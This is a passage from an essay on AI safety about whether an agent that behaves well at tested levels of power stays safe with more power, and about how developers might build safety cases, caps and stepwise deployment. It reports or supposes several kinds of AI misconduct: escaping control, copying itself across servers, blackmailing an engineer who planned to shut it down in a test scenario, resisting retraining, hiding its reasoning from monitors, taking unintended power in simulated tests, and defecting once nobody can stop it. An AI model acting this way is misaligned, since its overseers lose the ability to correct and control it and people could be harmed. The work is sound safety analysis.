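The payment stays small until p catches up with q, at which point no payment works. This AI may behave perfectly at every level of power below that threshold. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain of success would rebel, and hopes mainly to make deals with less powerful AIs, which could reveal their bad goals or help make their successors safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that these deals could remove the warning from early, failed rebellions. The reply was that an AI paid to show convincing evidence of its bad goals would provide a similar warning without the damage.

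This kind of risk aversion is useful for extrapolation because the AI's willingness to take a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. It also leaves room for error. With α = 0.000001, the AI in the $394 example would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent work. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because at α = 0.1 an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

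#### Whether rebellion is the risky choice

Byrnes questions whether a risk-averse AI would see cooperation as the safer option. He imagines a company that controls a risk-averse superintelligence, while another company may soon build a ruthless one that would destroy everybody, including the first AI. The first AI could give honest advice on how to prevent this, give advice that merely sounds good and collect its payment, or escape and deal with the threat itself. People may reject good advice because they don't understand it. If escaping offers the AI a better chance of survival, risk aversion is a reason to escape. In Byrnes's toy example, honest advice needs more than a 50% chance of working to compete with rebellion, and he doubts that it would have one.

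Forethought expects payment to help even in cases like this. An AI that receives money before a disaster can spend it on its goals, so the disaster is less complete from its point of view. If it is 90% sure it can do this, it will follow instructions that make the disaster up to about ten times as likely. Byrnes replies that the same motive could also do harm, because an AI that cares so much about $500 today may be content to give pleasing advice and let the disaster happen.

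A defender of the proposal conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, but suggested that people could hand the whole problem over to the AI, which would then not need to persuade anyone. Byrnes answered that an AI with this much freedom can take what it wants without risk. It might run 100 copies of itself on 100 servers, each with its own income and an untraceable bank account, and a promise of $500 would then be one of many possible sources of money.

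This exchange shows that the payment version depends on people keeping a good deal of power over the AI, so it is weakest where tests are also weakest. A real dislike of harm would not have this limitation. If resources can add at most 1 to an agent's utility and harming someone subtracts 1.5, the agent has no reason to harm someone for resources, even if it is certain to succeed. Its designers would have to make sure that the 1.5 doesn't shrink in unfamiliar situations, as they would with any learned dislike of harm.

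#### Testing the limit

Forethought suggests training AIs on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing them with prizes of up to $100,000. It reports early experiments on language models in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. These results are encouraging, but the models chose between gambles researchers offered them, and none had a real chance to take over. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether developers could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse so far outside its training.

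The limit must also apply to everything the agent wants. An AI could be risk-averse about points in a game but still want paperclips badly enough to attempt a takeover. Forethought therefore prefers to train with real resources, which an AI can convert into almost anything else. Similarly, an agent that wants only a limited amount of simulated food may have no limit on how much knowledge or admiration it wants.

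This risk aversion could be dangerous when combined with sympathy. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even worse fate. Approval Reward's restraining influence would therefore be even more important in a design with Sympathy Reward.

### Indifference to whether it could get away with it

An agent may refuse to harm people without considering whether it would succeed, in which case its chance of success can't change its decision. Carlsmith hopes for refusals of roughly this kind, based more on the action than on its long-term results. For example, an agent with a prohibition on lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if so, doesn't say it, without considering whether the lie would be discovered.

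The agent should take account of how much its power lets it affect others, and ignore only whether anyone could stop or punish it. For example, a doctor responsible for a million patients should check a new drug more carefully than one with ten patients, because an error would do more harm.

#### Changing the belief and nothing else

To test for this, experimenters need to change what an agent believes about its power without changing its options. They could give two copies of an agent the same village, hungry neighbor and store of grain, then tell one copy that the village guard is on duty and the other that the guard has left for good. The available actions and their immediate results are identical, so any difference in how often the copies take the neighbor's grain comes from the belief.

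If both copies defect in about 2% of 10,000 episodes, the experimenters can rule out a difference much larger than 0.4 percentage points. For an actor-critic agent, they can learn more from the critic's estimate of how bad each plan is. In the earlier example with a fixed gain at r = 16, the agent with s = 12 loses 17.9 by defecting, but only 12 when it believes that no punishment can follow. For the agent with s = 0, the same belief reduces the loss from 5.9 to 0. The experimenters can therefore estimate s without seeing either agent defect.

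They could also change the belief inside the network. First they record the network's internal activations, i.e., the numbers its units produce, in many situations where someone could stop the agent and many where nobody could. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v. While the agent is deciding what to do, they then replace its activations h with

h + λv

where λ controls the strength of the change. If v really represents being unstoppable, a larger λ should make the agent act as though nobody could stop it. As a control, they should add a random direction of the same size, because a large enough disturbance can change behavior by simply confusing the network.

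Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested closely resembles this experiment. Anthropic made the attempt after Sonnet's rate of misbehavior on existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0% (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). An experiment on power would similarly try to change the model's belief about who can stop it.

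If an agent behaves no differently when it could get away with harm, it may be indifferent to that fact, or it may not have realized it. To rule out ignorance, experimenters should show that the agent uses the information elsewhere. For example, an agent that stops hiding its grain when the guard leaves has clearly noticed that the guard is gone. If it still treats its neighbor the same way, indifference becomes a much better explanation.

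#### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. At its best, it could show that no part of an agent's decision whether to cause harm depends on its chance of getting away with it. This would be much stronger evidence than a clean test record because it would explain why the agent behaved well in the tests.

Researchers can now identify what many parts of a network represent. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but thinks some people have read far too much into it, since it doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved.

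Even if researchers found every neuron that represents being unstoppable, they would still have to trace its effects on the agent's decisions. An intervention can show that one such effect exists, but it is harder to show that there are none, because the influence may pass through many small steps or appear only in situations the tests didn't cover. Nanda and colleagues describe how the Google DeepMind interpretability team has turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks toward more practical problems. Fully demonstrating that an agent is indifferent to being unstoppable would probably require something closer to the ambitious reverse-engineering.

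Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable substitute for missing tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team now gives more attention to monitoring a model's internal activations because more of the model's thinking may be missing from its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A model like this could consider whether anyone can stop it and leave no trace in the text.

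#### Harm the agent fails to recognize

Indifference protects people only from actions that the agent recognizes as harmful. Carlsmith discusses the old worry that an AI with strong long-term goals will look for the nearest strategy that its prohibitions don't block. For example, an agent that would never steal grain might charge more for it than its neighbors can pay. More power usually gives an agent more strategies, so it could pass every test of believed power and still do great harm by a method it doesn't consider harmful.

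### Self-maintenance

An agent that values its own kindness has a reason to protect it. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her happy but indifferent to them, because she judges the offer by what she cares about now. An AGI with a similar attitude might avoid flatterers and keep in touch with people willing to criticize it. Power would make these precautions easier, so a good agent could become more stable as it gains power.

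The agent must already be kind and value its kindness. It must also notice when it starts becoming less kind, and be able to prevent this without harming anyone. The slow drift that Byrnes's pessimist fears could still make it less kind.

Suppose an agent's s starts at 12 and falls by 1% a year, and the gain from harming someone is always 10, with no punishment. After 19 years, s is below 10 and the agent defects. If the agent objects only when s falls by more than 5% in a single year, it never objects. If it compares s with the original value of 12, it notices a fall of more than 5% in the sixth year, which leaves it 13 years to act before it would defect.

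An agent with a fixed standard would resist moral progress as well as decay. For example, if it started with a mistaken belief about whose suffering matters, it would protect that belief. A commenter replying to Byrnes suggested that an AI could evaluate a change to itself by predicting where the whole process would lead. It might then reject a series of small changes because they would end in torture, without needing to preserve every concept it started with. The AI would still need a decent starting point and some willingness to defer to people.

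Reflection might keep an agent's values stable without making them wise or good. Forethought considers whether a sophisticated AI would reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The preference looks foolish, but it meets the usual conditions for consistent choice, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. An AI with cruel preferences could be just as consistent.

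Self-maintenance also fits poorly with refusals that consider only the present action. Carlsmith describes an agent that will not lie now even if its honesty will predictably cause it to tell five lies later. This agent's prohibition gives it no reason to protect its future honesty. An agent that tries to minimize its total number of lies has such a reason, but it may lie once today to prevent five lies tomorrow. It may also resist developers who want to retrain it, which Carlsmith counts as going rogue. Designers would probably want an agent that cares about remaining kind but won't deceive or overpower anyone to do so.

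#### Whether trained character carries over

Self-maintenance is more plausible if training can give an AI a general character. Otherwise, the AI may have only habits for familiar situations and no stable kindness to protect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios that tempted Claude models to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it has a little power over one person and a motive to use it.

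Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. In some sets, an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. In another, the AI advised a user who faced a dilemma, so the AI itself had no temptation to resist.

| Training examples | Approximate amount | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | none | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
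| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as about 28 times as much training on similar temptations, even though giving advice is quite different from acting on one's own. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

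The advice-trained model also did better in a broader audit. By contrast, training on temptations similar to those in the tests hid the problem more than it removed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This is a reason not to raise an agent's power in steps and train away each defection as it appears, because the agent might learn to pass at the tested levels without becoming any kinder.

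In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments designed to teach harmlessness. This work did not test whether the benefits would survive years of learning in a position of power.

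A model's character seems to depend partly on whom the model thinks it is playing. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Great power might cause a similar difference in behavior if an AI came to see itself as a ruler rather than as the assistant whose character it had learned.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from examples of good behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models generalized differently from that training and adopted different values. Two agents could therefore have the same final training in kindness, and perhaps the same test results, but apply that training differently in a position of power.

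Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and do not know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over to quite different situations, but developers can't yet assume that it will. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares moving from being a chatbot to running the world with asking a network trained on ordinary forks to recognize a two-tined wooden fork in unfamiliar light from an unfamiliar angle. An AGI with unchecked power would face a change at least this large.

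#### Whether safe motives must resemble human ones

Carlsmith thinks a social-instinct design can be safe even if its motives are quite strange by human standards, as long as they lead the AI to reject harmful bids for power in the situations it actually meets. Likewise, many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make. He thinks human-like values matter much more for an AI that is free to reshape the future as it likes, because small flaws could then have enormous effects.

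Strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to restrain an AI smarter than humans. His hope applies mainly to AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still limit.

Designers could add a firm refusal to seize power even if humans have no equivalent instinct, but human experience would then offer them less guidance. People have observed how pride and sympathy affect the behavior of kings and prison guards, but they have no such record for an invented motive.

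### Combining the arguments

The arguments cover different reasons for behavior to change, so a design could rely on several. Each table entry assumes that experimenters have checked the argument's premises.

| Argument | Less fear of punishment | Larger gains | New options | Slow change over a long reign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Yes, if the agent believes that nobody can punish it | Only gains as large as those in the tests | No | No |
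| Worst case inside the tested range | Yes, if the tests include the peak | Yes, if harming others really becomes less rewarding | No, since they could create a second peak | No |
| Bounded temptation, using payment | Only while payment is more likely than a successful rebellion | Yes | Only if they don't make rebellion the safer choice | No |
| Bounded temptation, using dislike of harm | Yes | Yes, if the dislike stays above the limit on gains | Only for actions the agent recognizes as harmful | No |
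| Indifference to getting away with it | Yes | No | Only for actions the agent recognizes as harmful | No |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | Partly, for options that would change its values | Yes, if it starts with good values and notices drift |

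## Deciding how much power the evidence supports

A company may have to decide whether to deploy its agent at r = 1,000 when it has a clean test record only up to r = 16 and a structural argument for higher levels. Industries with dangerous equipment often base such decisions on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers have since written safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A European Commission framework also requires AI companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

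### Claims, evidence and unsupported steps

A safety case begins with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Suppose a company wants an agent to run the food supply of a real town for a year. The company's main claim is that the agent won't let anyone go hungry for its own gain. The table shows one way to divide this claim, with a doubt about each part. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would break the argument.

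| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spares people when nobody can punish it | 3 million clean episodes at r = 16 | It recognized the tests |
| It dislikes harming people more than it wants anything the town offers | It refused a gain of 25 in a simulated village | The town offers something it wants more |
| This dislike won't fade within a year | No decline over ten simulated years | Real residents are more afraid to complain |
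| People can take back control within a day | Two successful drills | The agent had no reason to resist a drill |

The step from evidence to claim needs its own justification. For example, the two drills support the last claim only if the agent would give up control as readily when it had a reason not to. Reviewers can easily miss that a case leaves out this justification, because the evidence and the claim both look reasonable.

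Small doubts also add up. If all four claims must be true, and each independently has a 95% chance, the main claim has only an 81% chance. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) made this kind of calculation for part of an argument that an AI posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and each had to be about 99.3% certain for the seven together to be 95% certain. They expected this to be very hard, especially for judgments about the future.

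Google DeepMind argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised the safety case's clear structure but found little evidence that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone trying to hide anything. The reviewers also couldn't tell what Google DeepMind counted as severe harm, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

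An agent at r = 1,000 could harm people if it wanted to, so the company can't argue that the agent is safe because it is incapable of harm. The company's case would have to be mostly about the agent's motives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts arguments from inability for models that lack the abilities needed to cause an irreversible loss of human control, but it expects the necessary evidence to change as models improve.

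Feakins and colleagues think AI developers write safety cases too late. Developers tend to argue that a finished system is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they trust a plane mainly because of the design decisions that made a crash unlikely. A company building a social-instinct agent would similarly start its safety case before training by explaining its reasons for each term in the reward function, and would keep revising the case until it retired the agent.

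### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the company has a structural argument that the defection rate at r = 1,000 is no higher than at r = 16, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, assume the agent defects 67% of the time, the rate that the odds curve gave at r = 1,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were interested in whether particle colliders could destroy the world, combine such possibilities as follows:

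overall risk = P(sound) × (risk if sound) + P(flawed) × (risk if flawed)

With 3 million clean episodes at r = 16, the risk if the argument is sound is at most about one in a million. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.67 ≈ 0.067, or about 7%

Nearly all of the 6.7% overall risk comes from the possible flaw. If the company had run only 1,000 clean episodes instead of 3,000,000, the upper limit at r = 16 would be 0.3%, and the overall risk would rise only to 6.9%.

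More clean tests can lower the probability of a flaw only if an agent with that flaw would sometimes fail them. A clean record rules out an agent that follows the odds curve, but not one that has a threshold or recognizes every test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a similar limit for nuclear reactor protection systems. As clean runs accumulate, an assessor becomes more confident that either the software has no faults or the tests are perfectly correlated, but needs other evidence to tell which.

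The 7% is also the risk for a single opportunity. If the argument is flawed, the agent would defect at about two of every three opportunities, so the risk of at least one defection over ten opportunities rises to almost 10%.

Passengers on a new airliner face a less extreme version of this problem. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of new, certified models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, and the other 10% on one flight in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of model they are on accepts a risk of about one in 1,000. Safe flights gradually reduce this risk. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate that someone who is 80% sure the risk is below one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free flights before they can put it at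 one in 10,000. An airline can collect this evidence because people can still ground the other planes after a crash.

Before deployment, the company can do more about the risk by improving the argument than by running more tests at r = 16. Strigini recommends backup claims, which limit the risk if the main claim is wrong. For example, the company might be 90% sure that, even if the main argument failed, the agent would defect at most 5% of the time, because it also takes pride in keeping its promises.

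| What the company has, besides 3 million clean episodes | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| One argument with a 10% chance of a flaw | 6.7% |
| One argument with a 5% chance of a flaw | 3.3% |
| Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of a flaw | 0.7% |
| The same two arguments, if half of each 10% comes from a premise they share | 3.5% |
| One argument with a 10% chance of a flaw, plus the backup claim | 1.1% |

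A second argument helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. For example, one argument might be that an agent doesn't care whether it could get away with harm, and another that its dislike of harm outweighs any gain. Both traits protect people only from actions that the agent recognizes as harmful.

The 10% is a guess, since structural arguments about AGIs have no track record to check it against. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and they regard the retraction rate as a lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws. Untested claims about the motives of a new kind of mind are probably less reliable than the average paper, so 10% may well be too low.

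### Capping the agent's power

The company could avoid a long extrapolation by keeping the agent at r = 16. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an AI agent can do separately from what it may do. An agent able to run a whole workflow may still need a person's approval for each action. The company can later raise or lower the agent's permissions without reassessing its abilities.

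*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting where people use an AI, which tools and resources it can access, and what it has permission to do with them. People can apply these limits now, although researchers still disagree about which abilities would let an AI escape human control.

Limiting an agent's permissions may not limit its power. An agent that is only allowed to give advice becomes more powerful as people come to rely on it. If its power starts at r = 16 and grows by 10% a month, it passes r = 100 in the 20th month, even with the same permissions. A capable agent might also take power that nobody meant to give it, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of its simulated hacking tests.

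The agents that most need a cap are also the most likely to break it, because an agent that wants power has a strong reason to do so and a kind agent has little. Suppose a cap has a 2% chance of failing, whatever the agent's motives, and the agent is harmless as long as it holds. The overall risk then falls from 6.7% to about 0.13%. But if the cap fails half the time with agents for which the structural argument is flawed, the risk is still about 3.3%. The company therefore shouldn't count a cap as an independent safeguard unless it would hold against an agent that was trying to break it.

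Companies may also loosen a cap themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that competition may push them to spend less on safeguards such as limited permissions. Carlsmith points out that limits are easier to keep if people want an AI only for a narrow range of tasks. An agent that runs one warehouse may never need more than r = 16. An agent meant to reorganize a country's food supply needs wide control, so its owners can't cap it at the same level and still have it do the job.

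A cap works better if the company measures the agent's actual power. For example, it could check every month how long the town could feed itself without the agent, and reduce the agent's role if that time gets shorter.

### Raising power in steps

If the company does want r = 1,000, it can approach that level gradually, by doubling r six times from 16 to 1,024. The table compares an agent that follows the odds curve with one that never defects up to r = 100 and always defects above that level.

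| Doublings | Power level r | Defection rate, odds curve | Defection rate, threshold at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 32 | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | 64 | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 128 | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 256 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 | 512 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 1,024 | 67% | 100% |

The agent that follows the odds curve has about a 95% chance of defecting at least once in 50 opportunities at r = 32, so the company would probably get a warning in time to stop after the first doubling. The agent with the threshold never defects at r = 32 or r = 64, however long the company waits, but defects at r = 128. Smaller steps would reveal the failure closer to r = 100, where the agent can do less damage, but not before the agent crosses the threshold.

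The company needs stopping rules, which specify in advance what will make it halt or go back. It might return to the previous level after any confirmed defection and stay there until someone finds the cause. If it waits to choose a rule until something goes wrong, it will be tempted to explain the defection away. Evidence from operation can shrink the accepted range as well as extend it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes this for the cooling systems of the Large Hadron Collider, where an unexpected event may reveal that a safety margin was smaller than engineers thought.

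A good rule also covers near misses. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends tracking them because they are usually much more common than crashes, so developers can find and fix problems before people die. If the agent in charge of food ordered a delivery withheld and a human supervisor canceled the order, that might count as a near miss. Tracking near misses helps with agents that make mistakes or act on impulse, but an agent that is deliberately waiting may produce none.

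#### Growing a fleet and growing power

Makers of self-driving cars already expand in steps. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast they can do so. In one example, the maker starts out 80% confident that its cars are safe enough and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each new period. It can then plan for three times as much driving as it has completed without an accident. If it runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, it has 13 car-months of safe driving. This supports another 39 car-months, or a little over four months with nine cars. A single accident reduces the maker's confidence to zero.

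The calculation assumes that the chance of an accident per trip stays the same. Adding a ninth car doesn't make the other eight more likely to crash, but raising an agent from r = 64 to r = 128 can give it a new reason to defect. The company could use the formula to decide how many towns to serve at r = 64, but it would need a different justification for moving to r = 128.

#### Steps that people can reverse

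*The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes a bounded loss of control, which people can contain at a high cost, from a strict one, which is permanent. If people can still take back control at r = 128, a failure at that level may hurt them badly, but they can return to r = 64 having learned something. If they can't, they won't be able to reverse the third doubling or decide what happens after it.

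Raising power in steps therefore protects people only if the agent begins to defect while they can still stop it. A ruthless agent that is willing to wait would cooperate until they no longer could.

It may be hard to tell when people have passed this point. The *Playbook* calls loss of control a potentially creeping problem, because people may lose control well before any harm appears. Before each increase, the company could take the agent's power away for a week. If the town can't manage without the agent, nobody will want to switch it off in an emergency, and the current level may already be too high. Reversibility also depends on the agent's job. Zheng and colleagues note that people can undo a coding agent's changes but may not be able to undo the actions of an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant.

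### What early successes are worth

Carlsmith counts a first success on dangerous inputs as evidence for the method behind it, and adds that a safe and capable AI could help its developers prepare for the next increase in power. Success with real power removes some doubts that simulations can't, such as whether the agent cares about real people as much as simulated ones. It also rules out agents that would have defected at that level.

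But success doesn't rule out a ruthless agent that is waiting for more power. Even if the agent isn't deliberately waiting, success at one power level may reveal little about the next. Suppose the company has one of 100 possible agents but doesn't know which. Ninety are kind, six will each start to defect in a different one of the six doublings, and the last four will defect only above r = 1,024.

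| Clean doublings so far | Agents still possible | Chance that the agent is not kind | Chance that the next doubling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 97 | 7.2% | 1.03% |
| 5 | 95 | 5.3% | 1.05% |
| 6 | 94 | 4.3% | depends on where the last four thresholds lie |

The company has good reason to trust the agent more after five doublings without a failure, but the sixth is slightly more likely to fail than the first was, and a failure at that level would do more damage. If most thresholds lay at low power levels, early successes would be much more reassuring.

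Research on self-driving cars suggests how much old evidence can help in new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones, and more winter driving eventually stops increasing confidence. Even this limited benefit depends on 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A company that doubles an agent's power usually can't claim that the new situation is no more dangerous, though it could with good evidence that temptation peaks at a lower power level.

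Early successes seem most useful when the company uses them to check its structural argument. At r = 32 and r = 64, it can measure whether the agent still notices when people are hungry, whether larger gains tempt it more than expected, and whether its dislike of harm is fading. If any of these steadily worsened, the company would have a reason to stop, even if the agent had never defected.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. None scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real deployments. Uuk and colleagues suspect that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to score highly. A company that wants to give an AI so much power that people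 could not take back control would have to rely on its argument instead of such a test.

### Questions for a reviewer

An outside reviewer can help because a company that writes its own safety case has reasons to find it convincing. A polished document is also weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be, since an AI may have written it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, therefore want decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and to list what they don't understand. A reviewer of the company's case could ask:

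1. What may the agent do, for whom and for how long, and what would end the approval early?
2. Which harms does the case cover, and how bad would the worst of them be?
3. How far does the deployment go beyond the tests for each part of power, from control and punishment to new options and duration? Did any test combine the extremes?
4. Did the agent act in the tests, or only answer questions about what it would do? Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's answers about a described scenario are unlikely to represent how an agent built on that model would act.
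5. What is the evidence that the agent believed it had the power that the test was supposed to give it?
6. If the agent planned to behave well until nobody could stop it, which results would have been different?
7. Which structural argument covers the untested levels, and which of its premises has the least support? Could the backup argument fail for the same reason?
8. How likely does the company think it is that the argument is flawed, and what is the overall risk with that number included?
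9. If there is a cap, would it hold against an agent that was trying to break it? Who measures the agent's actual power, and how often?
10. Which result would stop the next increase, and does the person who has to stop it lose money or a job by doing so?
11. When did people last take the agent's power away, and how well did they manage without it?
12. Can the person who approves the deployment explain the argument without help, and name a finding that would change their mind?
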